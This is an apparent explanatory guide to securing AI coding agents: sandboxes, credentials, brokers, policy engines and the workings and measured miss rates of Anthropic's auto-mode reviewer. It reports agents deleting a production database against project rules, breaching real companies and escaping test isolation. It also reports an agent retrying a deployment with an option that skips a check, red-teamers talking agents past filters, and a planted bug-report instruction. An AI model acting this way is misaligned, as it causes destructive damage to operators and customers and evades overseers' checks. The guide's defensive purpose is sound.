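| Method | What it isolates | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux) | Selected processes, by restricting their access to files and the network | The kernel |
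| Container (Docker) | A group of processes with their own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same group, with an extra kernel-like program handling its requests | The kernel, with much less direct contact |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that divides it up |

NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation where possible and argues that the delay it adds is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. The maintenance agent runs unattended and reads text from strangers, so a virtual machine is a reasonable choice for it. An operating-system sandbox may be enough for a developer who watches the agent on a laptop.

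None of these methods helps much if the operator leaves a dangerous connection open. An agent in a virtual machine can still destroy production data if the machine has a route to production and a valid production credential. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's own credentials.

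The operator must also check which parts of the product the sandbox covers. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. NVIDIA notes that hooks, file-editing tools and the local servers that connect an agent to other software often run outside such sandboxes. Running the whole agent in a virtual machine avoids the need to track each part. Old code and forgotten keys build up on long-lived machines, so NVIDIA suggests discarding the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

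### What NVIDIA's testers found

By July 2026, NVIDIA's team had spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple interactive coding tools to assistants that are always on. Most were agents that people address through a chat service. In the agents that the testers managed to exploit, they typically found the same four failures:

- Unauthorised people could use the agent. Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
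- The agent's tools allowed it to run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted egress.
- Secrets were readable in plain text where the agent worked.

The testers often got past instructions and reviewing models by making harmful requests look innocent. They claimed to be administrators or to be debugging, built up to the request over many messages, or asked for a routine installation that executed code as a side effect. NVIDIA concludes that operators should rely first on controls that no conversation can change.

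Where tight egress limits were enforced, the testers could no longer connect directly to the agent's machine and had to carry out every step through the agent itself. They had to keep it cooperative, work around filters on its output and restart sessions after it began refusing, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They still persuaded agents to reveal credentials in chat replies, which is one reason NVIDIA wants secrets kept out of the agent's environment entirely.

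NVIDIA gives no failure rates and doesn't state how many agents it tested, how many it broke into or how much the egress limits slowed its staff. The four failures are therefore a good checklist, but an operator can't use them to estimate the risk to a particular agent. The claim that well-configured controls are "highly effective" rests on the testers' experience, and NVIDIA includes its own sandbox product among the options it recommends. The testers' account of how the limits slowed them is more persuasive than the general claim, because they are describing what hindered their own attacks.

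### OpenAI's settings, adapted to the maintenance agent

OpenAI (2026) has published some of the settings under which its own staff use Codex. Codex has three main sandbox modes. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands. The third mode removes the restrictions, and OpenAI's administrators do not permit it.

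| Setting | OpenAI's published value | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox modes | Read-only or workspace-write | Workspace-write only |
| Added writable directory | `~/development` | None beyond one fresh copy of the repository |
| Allowed domains | OpenAI's subdomains and Microsoft's login service | The model provider, issue tracker, code host and package mirror |
| Denied domains | `pastebin.com`, a site for sharing text publicly | The same, in case someone later widens the allowlist |
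| Unfamiliar domains | Ask for approval | Block, since nobody is watching overnight |
| Local network | Access to the agent's own machine switched on | The test database's exact address only |
| Web search | OpenAI's stored results, no live pages | The same, or off |
| Commands allowed outside the sandbox | Viewing change requests and inspecting Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers | Viewing change requests |

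The right-hand column is stricter because the maintenance agent has a narrower job than OpenAI's engineers. An engineer moves between projects and may need a whole directory of them, while the agent needs only one repository. Access to other repositories would let it make mistakes there without helping it do its job.

OpenAI lets administrators enforce the sandbox modes and the network policy through "requirements", which are settings that users cannot override. These apply to the desktop app, the command line and the code editor extension. The writable directory is set in the ordinary configuration file, so an operator who wants the same limit for everyone should check that users can't extend it.

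The Kubernetes rule allows any command that begins with "get", "describe" or "logs". These commands inspect the system without changing it, but "get" can also retrieve stored secrets if the agent's credential allows it and no other rule blocks it. When an agent reads text from outsiders, it is worth checking what even its read-only commands can return.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, that can deny Codex access to particular files inside a writable workspace, such as the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords. These profiles do not combine with the older settings. Unless an administrator has enforced the new system, a single leftover line that sets the old sandbox mode makes Codex use the old settings and ignore the profile, so a profile can be in the configuration file without being in effect.

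### The rule against combining three capabilities

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get text in front of the agent, data worth stealing and a way to send that data out. SANS and AWS therefore advise that no single component should combine untrusted content, sensitive data and outside communication. Rittenhouse, writing for AWS, expects designs that follow this rule to reduce the risk substantially. He gives no measurement, but the reasoning is sound because removing any of the three breaks the attack.

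If customers can read the maintenance agent's replies, its operator could close that channel by having the agent draft replies for an employee to post, though this would take up the employee's time and delay the answer. The operator could keep out untrusted content by having staff restate each bug report, but that would lose the error messages and odd details that often make a bug possible to find. Removing the sensitive data would mean removing the agent's access to the code.

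Another solution is to split the work between two agents. The first reads the customer's report, has no access to the code, and fills in a form with the page, the error code and the time. The second works on the code, sees only the form and cannot send anything outside. The form needs fixed fields because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instruction to the second agent. Bugs that don't fit the form go to a person.

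Some products could not serve their purpose if they followed the rule. An email assistant that reads incoming messages, searches old ones and sends replies has all three capabilities by design. Its operator can only narrow each capability, for instance by limiting searches to one folder and requiring the user's approval before it sends anything.

Operators also tend to overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. Fetching a web page is outside communication even if the agent submits no form, because the requested address can contain data. A chat reply can also leak data if the wrong person is asking, as NVIDIA's testers showed. The rule addresses only leaks. An agent that can't send anything outside might still follow a planted instruction to delete the test database, and an overeager agent might delete it without any attacker involved.

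### Checking that the boundary exists

In 2026, several leading AI companies relied on a network boundary that did not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the open connection behind the July disclosure to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environments. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The incidents came from six of those runs, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

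Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular in May. The simulated target shared its name with a real company, and the test system, which was supposed to be isolated, was connected to the internet. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised the systems as real, and that Google learned of the breaches from Irregular in late July. Google confirmed them in September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a misconfigured Irregular environment also gave its models access to the public internet, where one of them exploited a real website.

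These three failures were connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, attributes the incidents disclosed by then to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, and the reported details of the Gemini case fit the same pattern. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often companies misconfigure sandboxes, but they show how one supplier's error can remove the same protection from several customers at once, while each believes it is in place.

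The incidents also show why an operator can't conclude that a sandbox is secure just because nothing has gone wrong so far. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. At a rate of one in 10,000, a company could run 1,000 sessions with the connection open and have about a 90% chance of seeing no incident. A single attempt to connect from inside the sandbox would have revealed the open path. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped.

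For the maintenance agent, a short script can do this before each session. It has to run inside the sandbox, under the agent's account and with the agent's settings, and attempt the following:

- write a file outside the workspace and change a hook inside it;
- connect to a test server of the company's own that is not on the allowlist, once by name and once by numeric address;
- open a connection to the production database;
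- open a connection to the issue tracker.

Only the last attempt should succeed. Without it, a script with a broken network tool would report every destination as blocked. Codex includes a command that runs any other command in its sandbox, which makes such tests easy to write. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* quotes similar advice from Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis, who suggests building the sandbox from ordinary firewall rules and network segmentation, then looking for open ports.

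The check has to be repeated because conditions can change. A colleague may add a domain to the allowlist, an update may change a default, or, as Irregular found, an invented company's name may turn out to match a real website. An environment can also pass the script and still have an unknown flaw. The incident that prompted Anthropic's review began when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which no test of the configured rules would have found. The script does catch mistakes in those rules, and if any result is wrong, the harness should not start the session.

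## Giving the agent an identity and credentials

A sandbox determines which systems the agent can connect to, and the agent's credential determines what it can do on them. The maintenance agent has to reach the code host to do its job, so network rules alone won't stop it from deleting the repository, but a credential without delete permission will.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

An agent can log in as the person it works for, share a service account (an account for software) with other programs, or have its own identity. An agent with its own identity acts with limited authority that a person grants it for a task, which security engineers call delegation.

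| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Name in the logs | How to revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's credentials | Everything the user can reach with them | The user's | Change the password or end the login, which also interrupts the user |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program sharing the account needs | The account's, whichever program acted | Replace the key in every program that uses it |
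| Its own identity with delegated authority | Only what both the agent and the user may do, within the task's limits | The agent's and the user's | Disable the agent or withdraw one delegation |

The easiest arrangement is for an agent to use its user's credentials, and this often happens without anyone deciding on it. A developer who starts an agent on a laptop usually gives it access to everything their own account can open. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their personal and company logins as a common pattern. If such an agent deletes a customer record, the log shows the developer's name, so nobody can tell from it whether the developer or the agent deleted the record.

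A shared service account keeps the employee's name out of the logs but hides which program acted. It also makes a stolen key more damaging. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys that are never changed or that several agents share. A thief with such a key acts under a trusted agent's name, and monitoring tuned to normal behaviour may not detect it.

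NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, and tying them to the user or system that operates it. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the six agencies also want organisations to treat every agent as a distinct identity. It quotes a commentator who would assign each agent a human owner to approve its access.

Delegation usually works through OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another. When an employee assigns a bug to the maintenance agent, the employee logs in to an authorisation service and approves access to one repository. The service then issues a token that lists the permitted operations and expires after, say, an hour. The agent never receives the employee's password. For the logs to be useful, the token has to identify both the agent and the employee, and the code host has to record both. Many services check only a token's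 signature and expiry date, so a token can keep working after someone withdraws the delegation, which is one reason to keep its lifetime short.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, also relies on OAuth for authorisation, according to the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An MCP feature called elicitation lets tools request more information from the user in the middle of a task. NIST points out that such a request could be for a password, which would put the agent back to acting as the user. MCP includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but this doesn't prevent a badly designed tool from requesting it.

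The agent also has to prove its identity, and a stored password would be one more secret that could be stolen. Booth and colleagues are considering identifying agents with SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can still use its rights on behalf of the wrong person. This is known as the confused deputy problem, in which someone manipulates a program with more access than they have into doing what they could not do themselves.

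The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, so the insider destroys evidence without having permission to touch the logs. In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity.

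NVIDIA recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of the person invoking it. Under that rule, the update agent would have refused to delete the logs because the insider had no right to do so. The system has to check permissions on every request. The agencies describe a customer support agent whose permissions are checked only at startup. An attacker who later compromises one of its components can use the old approvals to reach account functions that should require a new check.

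The rule is harder to apply to the maintenance agent, because a customer writes the bug report but an employee assigns it. The customer's rights wouldn't let the agent open the source code, but with the employee's rights it could follow a request hidden in the report and paste a configuration file into its reply. The code host would allow the read because the employee's agent is permitted to read that file. File permissions can't let the agent read a file to fix a bug while stopping it from leaking the contents, so the operator also has to control where the contents can go, for example by having an employee post the replies.

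Matching permissions doesn't stop an attack like EchoLeak either, because the victim's own permissions are enough to steal the victim's data.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies car-rental software. Crane, the company's founder, gave his account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

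The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found an API token for this in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked.

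Crane claimed that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

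Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but Crane might have needed a production token to manage his live domains, and that token could perhaps still have deleted the volume.

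The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Crane restored the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

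By Sunday, Crane was reporting that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data only for a weekend. But Crane could not count on the off-site copies, because for more than a day Railway had been unable to tell him whether recovery was possible.

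Cooper also described the agent as having been "granted" the token, whereas Crane and Abdelwahab both say the agent found it. PocketOS never meant the agent to use the token, so a list of the permissions it deliberately gave the agent would not have shown the danger. An operator has to list every credential the agent can read.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, recommends that an agent's permissions not exceed those of the person deploying it. That rule would not have saved the database, because Crane had created the token with his own account's rights and could have deleted the volume himself. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but its advice to limit each token to the minimum the work requires fits this case better, since the agent needed far fewer rights than Crane had.

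Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server instead of using a token from a file. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and the server issues short-lived tokens that never reach the disk. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still misuse one of them, so Abdelwahab's claim that this set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

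### Keeping secrets where the agent can't read them

PocketOS's stray token was not unusual. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, `.env` files, command histories and `.netrc` files, where command-line tools keep logins. These tools are a particular problem because they save credentials in predictable places and readily print them. Some of the tokens were OAuth refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, so a thief can keep renewing access long after the first access token expires.

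Developers often give a program its secrets as environment variables, values it receives when it starts, to avoid writing them to disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only a company's own code runs in the container. But an agent with a shell can list them all with one command, `printenv`. The output then enters the model's context and probably the session log.

NVIDIA's recommendations cover both who can use the agent and what it can read:

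- Let only explicitly authorised people use the agent, with no more rights than they have themselves.
- Never give the agent access to persistent secrets.
- Store secrets in a secrets manager, a service that releases them on request, and load each one only into the memory of the process that needs it.
- Keep secrets out of the agent's context and the environment where it runs commands.
- If a task needs a credential, issue a short-lived token with narrow rights and revoke it as soon as the task ends.

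The testers report that agents that ignored unauthorised people were significantly harder to attack. Their advice about secrets is based on the credentials they extracted through chat.

OpenAI stores its staff's logins for Codex and the tools it reaches through MCP in the operating system's keyring, an encrypted store for passwords and keys. Staff have to log in through ChatGPT with the company's workspace, so Codex activity appears in the company's compliance logs.

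A keyring prevents an agent from coming across these logins while searching text files. It gives less protection against a program running under the same user account, because it may release the secret to that program on request. It also protects only the logins stored in it. If PocketOS had kept Cursor's own login in a keyring, the Railway token would still have been in its file.

### How a credential broker works

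A credential broker uses secrets on the agent's behalf, so the agent can work with a service without holding the credential for it. For example, after the maintenance agent fixes a bug, it can push (send) the change to the code host through the broker.

1. The agent asks to push its change to a branch named `agent/4812`. The request contains no credential.
2. The request goes to the broker, a proxy that runs outside the sandbox under a different account. The broker identifies the session from the connection itself, because the agent could write any name into the request.
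3. The broker checks whether this session may push to this branch of this repository, and on which employee's authority.
4. If the rules allow it, the broker obtains a token that covers only that repository and expires after a few minutes. The long-lived key it uses to obtain the token stays in a secrets manager that the agent can't reach.
5. The broker adds the token to the request and sends it to the code host, which checks the token and accepts the push.
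6. The broker removes any credentials from the response and returns the result to the agent. It records the session, the employee and the operation, then revokes the token or lets it expire.

The secret never enters the agent's files, environment variables or context, so no one can talk the agent into revealing it. Project Navi, a small firm responding to NIST's draft, proposes a similar design in which three separate containers hold the agent, the broker and a privileged program that carries out the work.

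A badly configured broker can still leak the token. It must add the token only to requests for the intended host, or the agent could send a request to an attacker's server and the broker would include the token. The broker also has to read each request to add the token, so the agent must send web requests to it unencrypted over a private connection, or the broker must decrypt them. Some operations also return new secrets. If the broker lets the agent create an API key, the response gives the agent the kind of credential the broker was supposed to keep from it.

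Some tools won't run unless they hold a credential themselves. In that case, the operator can give the agent a token that expires within a few minutes and works on only one repository, which limits the damage if the agent leaks it. Ordinary tokens work for anyone who presents them, so NIST recommends defending against theft with DPoP, a protocol that also requires the sender to prove possession of a private key. A stolen token is then useless without the key. This doesn't help if the key is stored where the thief can reach it, such as in the same folder as the token.

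### What a broker doesn't prevent

The broker carries out every operation that its rules allow, whatever the reason for the request. An agent with permission to push code can therefore introduce a security hole, and one with permission to post replies can reveal a customer's address. Short-lived tokens do little to prevent such misuse. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a five-minute token with the same rights would still have allowed it.

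A broker with loose rules could still have allowed the PocketOS incident. If it had attached the account-wide token to any request to Railway, the agent could have deleted the volume without seeing the token. To prevent that, the rules have to specify the permitted operations as well as the destination. Permission to add or remove domains would have been enough for the token's intended use.

The broker is also an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over can get every token it can issue. Its own key should therefore cover only the systems its agents use. The company shouldn't run one broker with administrator rights for all its agents.

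### The maintenance agent's permissions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. This is easier for a program whose steps the operator knows in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and they leave the question open. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre in charge (NCCoE), offers a summary of the comments, but the centre has not yet published its planned practice guide.

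An operator can use the agent's job description to list the operations it needs to perform on other systems. Bug fixing, for example, is open-ended but requires few such operations.

| Operation | Permission | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read source code | Yes | One repository, until the session ends |
| Push changes | Yes | Branches whose names start with `agent/`, without rewriting history or deleting branches |
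| Open a change request | Yes | An employee reviews and merges it |
| Change build or deployment settings | No | An employee edits these files |
| Run tests | Yes | Inside the sandbox, with no credentials beyond test-database access |
| Read and change test data | Yes | A database account that exists only on the test server and can't delete the whole database |
| Read bug reports | Yes | Reports about this product |
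| Reply to a bug report | Draft only | An employee posts the reply |
| Download libraries | Yes | Read-only access to the internal mirror |
| Read cloud logs | Yes | Test environment only |
| Read or change production | No | The agent's cloud role has no production rights |
| Create keys, accounts or permissions | No | This applies to the test environment too |

The largest change from the original setup is to the cloud role, which belonged to the same account as production. The minimum is to remove the role's production rights. Moving the test environment to a separate cloud account is safer, because a later mistake in the role's settings would be less likely to give the agent access to production.

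Ordinary access tokens may not be precise enough for this list, because many grant only broad permissions, such as writing to a repository. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request more detailed permissions. If the code host doesn't support permissions that detailed, the broker can check the branch name before it adds the token, and the code host can separately block direct changes to the main branch.

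Pushing a branch can also give the agent access that the table appears to deny. On many projects, each push starts an automatic build on a server that holds deployment keys. A test written by the agent would run there and could read those keys. The operator should build the agent's branches on machines without deployment keys and give builds access to the keys only after an employee has merged the change.

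Each session also needs to run under a specific employee's authority. For overnight work, that employee can be the person who put the bug in the queue. If that employee leaves the company or loses access to the repository, the broker should stop issuing tokens for the session.

In the earlier monthly example, 17 dangerous actions got past the reviewer. With these permissions, any that needed production rights would fail, but an attempt to empty a shared test table would still succeed. The six agencies might consider even these permissions too broad, because they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and most companies regard their source code as sensitive.

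The list will grow as the agent runs into refusals and colleagues ask for exceptions. The agencies' procurement agent kept its excessive access because the company reviewed its permissions only at deployment. Exceptions should expire by default, and the operator can check the broker's log for permissions the agent has stopped using. Each new kind of token is also worth testing by trying a forbidden operation on something disposable. If PocketOS had tried to delete an empty test volume with its domain token, it would have learned that the token could delete volumes.

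## Approving or refusing each action: rules, people and automatic reviewers

Even with narrow permissions, the maintenance agent can misuse the access it still has, for example by emptying a test table that colleagues are using or pushing a change that nobody requested. An operator can catch some of these actions by having a fixed rule, a person or an automatic reviewer approve or refuse each action before it runs.

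### Fixed rules and policy engines

A fixed rule matches an action by its form. In OpenAI's settings for Codex, a rule consists of the first words of a command, a written justification, and a decision to let the command run outside the sandbox, require approval or block it. Claude Code has similar allow, ask and deny rules. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks.

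Rules that match the text of a shell command are unreliable, because a shell offers many ways to write the same operation. If an operator requires approval for commands that begin with `git push`, the agent could write `git -C shop push`, which also pushes but doesn't match the rule. Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the full command in such cases. Allow rules can match more than intended. For example, a rule that lets a particular script run may also let it run with a destructive option that nobody thought of.

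Sometimes the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. A command that deletes `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal directory, looks the same whichever directory the variable points to. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to Sottiaux, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory, then deleted the personal directory by mistake. Most cases occurred in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor an automatic reviewer switched on. Claude Code's reviewer now blocks a forced deletion of a whole directory if the command names it only through a variable whose value the reviewer can't find in the conversation. The agent can retry with the path written out.

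A policy engine avoids much of this trouble by working with structured requests. Suppose the maintenance agent has a dedicated tool for pushing code. The harness turns each call into a request that names the agent, the operation, the repository and details such as the branch. The engine compares the request with the company's policies and returns "allow" or "deny", and the harness runs the call only if the answer is "allow". Rittenhouse and Johnson name two such engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, according to Help Net Security. In Cedar, the agent's permission to push could look like this:

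```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"push",
  resource == Repository::"shop"
)
when { context.branch like "agent/*" && !context.force };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` policy matches, a rule known as default deny. A matching `forbid` policy overrides every permit. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default deny for tool calls the most important pattern in agent security, because it still works when the model misbehaves or an attacker has planted text in the model's context. Cedar doesn't consult a model, so identical requests get identical answers, and a team can test its policies like any other code.

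The engine can check only what the request contains. If the agent can also push through a shell, the engine receives the command as one string, and the problems of text matching return. Risky operations therefore need their own tools, and the shell must have no credentials for those operations.

A policy of this kind can't determine what the user meant. For example, it can allow an agent to cancel jobs on a cluster, but it can't identify which job an employee means by "cancel my job". Rittenhouse and Johnson propose letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence in them is high, and sending every high-impact action to a person, whatever the confidence score.

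### How well people review

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The 97% is weak evidence of this by itself. If one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous, a person who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99% of them all. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

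Many users take steps to avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow interpreters such as Python, and so in practice allow any command. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

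Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent without restrictions. When a company requires approval for every action, users may allow so many commands in advance that agents rarely need approval.

#### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then compared the testers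 with Claude Code's auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. People who approve as these testers did would add very little as a second check behind an automatic reviewer.

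The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's detection rate stayed level. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they missed most dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose, so they probably read the prompts less carefully than an engineer connected to her company's database would. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence about people who click through routine prompts, but little evidence about an expert who gets one request a day and has ten minutes to examine it.

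Some of Anthropic's customers keep human approval for such cases. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are a vendor's success stories, but the practice fits the study. People should be asked to approve only a small number of important actions.

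The approval request should also give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. A reviewer who sees only "Run this database command?" may approve it without thinking. A better request from the maintenance agent would include the server, the table, the number of rows the command would delete, the employee's original instruction and the time of the last backup. The harness should look up these facts itself, because the agent could be wrong about them.

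### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic, an action passes through up to three tiers in the March 2026 design.

The first tier lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with commands that the user's rules allow. When auto mode starts, it sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including those for whole interpreters, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force.

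The second tier allows file edits inside the project directory, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the third tier, the reviewer. That includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer model works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single word, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the first stage flags an action, the model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage is slower, but it runs on few actions and can reuse most of the computation from the first.

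The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by what it would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer assesses the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, the reviewer treats the whole chain as one action. It then checks whether the user authorised that effect. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than authorisation, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

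A company can adapt three parts of the instructions: which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. The March version came with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security (by switching off logging, for instance), trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. In one logged case of bypassing review, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

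#### What the reviewer doesn't get to read

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent trying to get past an obstacle can produce a convincing argument, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier.

Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls from the reviewer, since planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a customer's bug report tells the maintenance agent to post its configuration file to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer receives an employee's request to fix a crash and the command that would send the file to a stranger, but not the bug report. The request and the command are enough for it to refuse.

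Without tool results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel job `abc123` got the ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the reviewer more resistant to planted text. In its tests, the reviewer also did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's explanations and the tool results. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

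#### Planted text, helper agents and refusals

The working agent still has to read tool results, so a separate probe scans them for planted instructions. If the probe finds something suspicious, the agent still receives the content, but with a warning to treat it with caution and return to the user's request. An attack therefore has to get past the probe, sway the agent and produce an action that looks authorised to a reviewer that never received the planted text.

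Agents can also hand part of a task to a helper agent. The helper's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so a reviewer that saw only the helper's session would treat anything in them as authorised. Auto mode checks the task before the handoff, when the user's request is still available for comparison. When the helper finishes, auto mode reviews its full record of actions in case the helper read something malicious. If this review finds a problem, auto mode warns the main agent but still returns the results.

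When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and hands the decision to the user. Harmless work should rarely reach either limit by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless reviewed actions would average 0.8 refusals. But false alarms can cluster. For example, the reviewer may refuse every attempt to use an internal server that nobody has told it about.

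Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in auto mode by default, and the company reports one case in which this may have prevented large losses. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A single agent can therefore cause damage on that scale with ordinary commands, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the reviewer catches them.

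### What auto mode missed in March

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms, real tool calls | Missed, real overeager actions | Missed, artificial attempts to send data out |
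|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

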